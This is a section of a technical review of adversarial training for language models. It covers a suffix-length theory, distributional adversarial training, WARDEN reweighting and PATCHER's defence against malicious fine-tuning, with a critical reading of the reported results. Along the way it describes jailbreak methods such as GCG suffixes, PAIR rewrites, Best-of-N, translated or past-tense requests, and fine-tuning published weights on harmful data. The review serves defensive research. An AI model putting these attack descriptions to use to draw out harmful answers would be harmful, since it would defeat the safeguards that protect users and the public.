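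Bianchettin and colleagues tested TgRA at its training budget with two gradient-based attacks, PGD-20 and PGN, and with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. On unshifted CIFAR-10 with β = 6, TgRA scored 53.18% under Square Attack, compared with 46.94% for the TRADES version, so its lead isn't limited to gradient-based attacks. They didn't test larger budgets or use AutoAttack, under which LBGAT lost its lead over TRADES.

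## Adversarial training of language models against longer and different attacks

A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. In adversarial training, a program makes jailbreaks against the model and the model learns to refuse them. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so lower is better.

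### What limits an attack on text

The pixel budget keeps a perturbed image close to the original, so the original label still applies. Text has no equally natural budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A jailbreak also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of any particular prompt. As Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out, what matters is whether the answer is harmful, whichever prompt produced it. Researchers limit attacks in three other ways:

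- **Length of an added string.** The attacker appends a suffix to a harmful request, and the budget is the number of tokens in it.
- **Size of a change to the word vectors.** A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, a program can shift these numbers directly with gradient steps, much as PGD shifts pixel values. This is far cheaper than searching for actual words, but the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any text that a person could type.
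- **Number of fine-tuning steps.** If a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can continue training the model on harmful examples. The attack then changes the weights, and the prompt can stay as it is.

### The square-root result for suffixes

Longer suffixes tend to make stronger attacks, but finding them during training takes more time and memory. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on much shorter suffixes, with a length of the order of √M, is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. For M = 400, the training length would be 20 tokens multiplied by an unknown constant. If the constant were 5, the training suffixes would need 100 tokens.

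Their proof concerns a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, which works with numbers instead of words. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem. An example consists of an input x with d coordinates and its label y = w · x, where the vector w is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict the label of a new input x_q. With the starting weights that Fu and colleagues assume, its prediction has the form

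$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i\Big)^{\!\top}A\,x_q$$

where n is the number of examples in the prompt and A is a matrix that the model learns. If the coordinates of the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the average in brackets is an estimate of w.

The attacker appends M more examples and shifts the input of each by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, leaving the labels unchanged. Training uses M_train such examples and the test uses M_test. Because the exact worst case is hard to analyse, Fu and colleagues study training on a simpler loss that is never smaller than the true one. They also assume that ε is of the order of √d, about the length of a typical input, and that both suffix lengths are at most of the order of N. The robust error, half the expected squared error under attack, then satisfies

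$$\text{error}\;\le\;O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The fraction in the last term is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so the last term stays the same if the training length grows with the square root of the attack length. For example, the fraction equals 1 for a training length of 10 and an attack length of 100, and also for a training length of 20 and an attack length of 400.

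The square-root rule holds only while N stays fixed, because the last term also contains N². But the assumptions require N to grow with the attack length. If N grows in proportion to M_test, M_train must also grow in proportion to M_test to keep the last term constant.

An example with made-up values shows how much N matters. Suppose d is 10, N is 400, the attack length is 400, ε² is 10, and the input coordinates are independent with variance 1. Fu and colleagues' unsimplified theorem then gives these limits. The middle column shows the average prediction without an attack, as a share of the correct value.

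| Training length | Average prediction | Upper limit on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | 513 |
| 20 | 80% | 351 |
| 100 | 20% | 41 |
| 400 | 4% | 21 |

Training at the square root of the attack length lowers the limit by only about a third. Longer training attacks lower it much further, but mainly because the model learns to ignore the examples and predict values close to zero. A model that always predicts zero has a robust error of 5 here, which is below all of these limits. So the theorem can't show that adversarial training produces a useful model, although the true errors may be well below the limits.

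### Tests of suffix length on open models

Fu and colleagues also trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used GCG, a gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes, with training suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Each batch contained 8 jailbreaks and 56 ordinary instructions, which helped keep the model useful. The test suffixes had 5 to 120 tokens, and the test search ran for more than three times as many steps as the training search, so the test attacks differed from the training attacks in search strength as well as length.

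When the test attack was also GCG, the attack success rate correlated with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. With other suffix attacks, the correlation was significant for only some models. Two of these attacks almost never succeeded after adversarial training, which left little variation in their success rates to correlate with the ratio.

A correlation doesn't test the square-root law, because attack success should rise with the attack length and fall with the training length under many other laws too. M_test / M_train would probably also correlate with success, and Fu and colleagues don't compare exponents. Their longest attack had 120 tokens, the square root of which is about 11, and four of their six training lengths were well above that.

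Their results for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, allow a rough comparison. The table shows success rates for GCG.

| Test suffix length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Trained with 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| Trained with 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The square-root law fits the attack success rates better than the ratio M_test / M_train does. If success depended on that ratio, training with 5 tokens and testing with 20 should give the same rate as training with 20 and testing with 80, but the rates were 30% and 6%. Under the square-root law, training and testing with 5 tokens should match training with 20 and testing with 80, and those rates were closer, at 11% and 6%. But the success rate against the model trained with 20 tokens doesn't rise with attack length,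 so attack length may stop mattering once the training suffixes are long enough.

Short training suffixes are useful even if the law is wrong. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Training Vicuna-7B this way took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. The trained models became less useful, though their answers still won about half or more of the comparisons with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

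Training on longer suffixes did not help in the same way against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the whole request. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR succeeded for 84% of requests before adversarial training, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. Defending against rewritten requests seems to require more varied training prompts.

### Distributional adversarial training

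Hu and colleagues argue that existing methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but train on too few prompts. A model may refuse a harmful request that has an elaborate suffix attached, yet answer the same request when someone translates it into a less common language or puts it in the past tense. Such prompts are ordinary language and don't depend on the weaknesses of one model. They can succeed because a small, fixed set of training prompts contains nothing like them. In the terms used for image classifiers, this failure is mainly a robust generalisation gap.

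Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds prompts from a diffusion language model. A diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together, so it can propose many different prompts that might lead to a given answer, whereas an ordinary language model continues a prompt from left to right. For each type of harmful request in the training data, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the original model, which gave 1,600 in total.

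Training then shifts the word vectors of these prompts to make a harmful answer more likely, and teaches the model to refuse. Hu and colleagues limit the strength of the search by capping the number of steps, but they set no budget for the size of the shift. A further penalty keeps the model's outputs on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

They also prove that a better generator gives a better estimate of the true loss. Let B be the largest possible loss, and let v measure how far the generated prompts differ from natural ones, on average over the harmful answers. Here v is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. Then

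$$\big|R_{\text{natural}}-R_{\text{generated}}\big|\;\le\;2Bv$$

where each R is an expected loss under attack. With B = 5 and v = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1. Measuring v for natural language would be very hard, however, and the inequality concerns the average over everything the generator could produce. Training used only the most effective 16 of each 1,000 prompts, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly to the trained model.

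The next table shows attack success rates for Meta's Llama-3-8B. CAT perturbs word vectors on a fixed set of prompts, and MixAT combines such perturbations with attacks on the text itself. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. The "Generated" attack uses the same kind of diffusion model as DAT's training. In the next column, a request counts as broken if any attack succeeds, including the plain request, which is the rule AutoAttack applies to images. The last column shows how often the model answered safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

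| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Generated | Any attack | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The combined attacks succeeded less than half as often against models trained with DAT as against those trained with MixAT. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate was 18% with DAT and 75% with MixAT. DAT needs both generated prompts and perturbations. Training on generated prompts without perturbations left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N, and training with perturbations but no generated prompts left it vulnerable to the generated attack.

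Nearly all of this improvement comes from the generated attack, which resembles DAT's training data. The test requests came from a different collection, so the result shows that robustness carried over to new requests. But against GCG and PAIR, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT on Llama-3-8B. The comparison includes no translated or past-tense prompts, so it doesn't measure the weakness that motivated the method.

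Hu and colleagues' other experiments support the idea that coverage matters. Increasing the number of generated prompts for each type of request from 1 to 16 lowered the generated attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000 gave a success rate of 61%. A single effective prompt therefore protected the model better than 16 ineffective ones, so the number of prompts alone can't explain DAT's benefit.

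### WARDEN and the hardest examples

WARDEN keeps the existing training prompts and gives more weight to those on which the model does worst. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced it as an addition to methods that perturb word vectors. These methods usually minimise the average loss, in which a few very successful attacks can disappear among many failures. WARDEN minimises the worst average that any reweighting of the examples could produce, as long as the weights stay within a set distance r of equal weights. For a batch with losses L₁ to L_n, the objective is

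$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big\}$$

where κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example has a weight proportional to exp(L_i / (λ + κ)). Suppose that three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the third example gets 38% of the weight, only a little more than an equal share. If λ + κ is 1, it gets 79%.

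The program can learn λ gradually along with the model's weights, or solve for the best λ at every update. The table shows both versions added to CAT, MixAT and the related method CAPO. Average attack success covers plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and two automatic attacks.

| Model and base method | Choice of λ | Attack success, without WARDEN | Attack success, with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, without | Harmless requests answered, with |
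|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Solved | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

WARDEN lowered attack success most in models where the base method had left many weaknesses, but two of these models also began to refuse many harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the attack success and refusal rates should be read together. The Mistral result is the most convincing because attack success fell by more than half while the model still answered almost every harmless request.

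The smaller improvements are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on only 40 harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks' average success rate was 1.3% against the CAT model that its developers released and 6.3% against the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained. This difference is larger than the one from adding WARDEN with a solved λ.

The strength of the reweighting also matters. On Mistral-7B, attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose at larger values, probably because training concentrated on too few examples. With a fixed λ of 5, attack success was 53.6%, worse than for CAPO without reweighting. The poor results of GAIRAT, which reweights images in a similar way, suggest the same risk.

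WARDEN and DAT address different weaknesses. WARDEN reweights existing training examples, so it can't supply kinds that are missing, such as translated requests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting gives no guarantee against very different attacks. DAT adds new kinds of prompts but weights all the prompts it keeps equally. The two methods could be combined, but their published results aren't comparable because Zhang and colleagues didn't test WARDEN against the generated attack that broke CAT and MixAT.

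### Simulating malicious fine-tuning

Refusal training gives little protection if an attacker can change the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which tries to make a model's refusals survive further training on harmful examples. It alternates between two stages:

1. In the attack stage, a copy of the model trains on harmful examples for T_train steps. The resulting change in its weights is the attack vector δ.
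2. In the defence stage, the original model trains to give safe answers both with its own weights θ and with the attacked weights θ + δ. The two losses count equally, and δ stays fixed for many updates.

Keeping δ fixed makes long simulated attacks practical. The main experiments used 15 rounds, each with 300 attack steps and 1,000 defence updates. Running a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would have taken 4.5 million attack steps instead of 4,500. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

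The real attacker trains for T_test steps, usually more than the simulation. PATCHER therefore follows a gradient that differs from the one it would need for the full attack. Let σ be the size of this error relative to the correct gradient. If the real attack uses the same harmful data and the same small learning rate η as the simulation, then for T_train ≤ T_test

$$\sigma\;\le\;\eta\,\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

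M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change with the weights, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The part with T_test − T_train disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The other part remains because PATCHER treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on the starting point of the attack. A second result shows that reusing δ for k updates adds an error proportional to η²k, which is small if k is moderate.

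In the experiments, the real attack lasted 2,000 steps. A model trained against 50 simulated steps had little protection, and robustness improved quickly as the simulation grew to 300 steps. Beyond that, longer simulations helped less and less.

The bound predicts the direction of this change, but not that the gains come early and then level off. Going from 50 to 300 steps reduces the difference in steps by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700, and the bound keeps falling at the same rate up to 2,000 steps. The researchers suggest that the gains level off because the simulated and real attacks use different data and diverge. A longer simulation also changes the weights more, which alone could explain the early gains.

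The attacker's data made a large difference. The table shows how often attacked models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful answers to requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection. PATCHER's simulated attacks used examples from BeaverTails.

| Source of the attacker's harmful data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
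| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's lead shrank from 38 points to 5 when the source of the harmful data changed, but stayed about the same when the attacker trained on the same data for more steps. The attacker's training method also mattered. The average success rate was 44.9% with one alternative optimiser and 4.0% with another, and a different training objective raised it above 40%. A real attack can therefore differ from the simulation in several ways, and the number of steps is perhaps not the most important.

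The size of PATCHER's benefit also depends on which judge scores the answers. With the main judge, a language model, the average attack success rate on three test collections was 30 points lower for PATCHER than for ordinary safety training. With four other judges, the difference was only 3 to 6 points. PATCHER did better with every judge, but the main result may greatly overstate its lead.

PATCHER also gave some protection against jailbreak prompts, although it never trained on any. With PATCHER, GCG succeeded for 15.0% of requests, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training. PAIR succeeded for 53.5%, compared with 95.5% after ordinary safety training.

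### What carries over from image classifiers

The shortage of training data seems to be the problem that carries over most clearly from image classifiers to language models. Training on more generated prompts made language models more robust to new requests, much as synthetic images improved results on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' proof on this point, but the proof doesn't establish how many prompts a language model needs.

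Language models also need to be tested with varied attacks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GCG had a success rate of 3% against Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. Best-of-N succeeded for 56% of requests and the generated attack for 92%. Testing with GCG alone would have been as misleading as testing an image classifier with a single weak attack.

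Image classifiers and language models differ more in how they respond to attacks that exceed the training budget. Image classifiers trained far below the test budget lost much of their robustness, as did the language model trained with 5-token suffixes, but the language model trained with 20-token suffixes resisted suffixes six times as long. This may be because 20 tokens already give an attacker most of the useful options, whereas an image perturbation eight times as large can erase features that a smaller one leaves intact.

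Clean anchors take a different form in CAPO and DAT. CAPO trains the model under attack to prefer a refusal by a set amount more than the original model does on the unperturbed prompt, so the clean output serves as a baseline to exceed. DAT uses the original model's outputs as targets, but only for ordinary prompts. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues separate the effect of these anchors from that of the rest of the method.

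None of these four studies shows whether language models suffer from robust overfitting, because none tracks attack success on new requests during training. Fu and colleagues trained for only 125 updates, which may be too few for robustness to start declining. Saving the model at regular intervals and attacking each version with new requests would show whether robustness peaks before training ends, and therefore whether early stopping would help.
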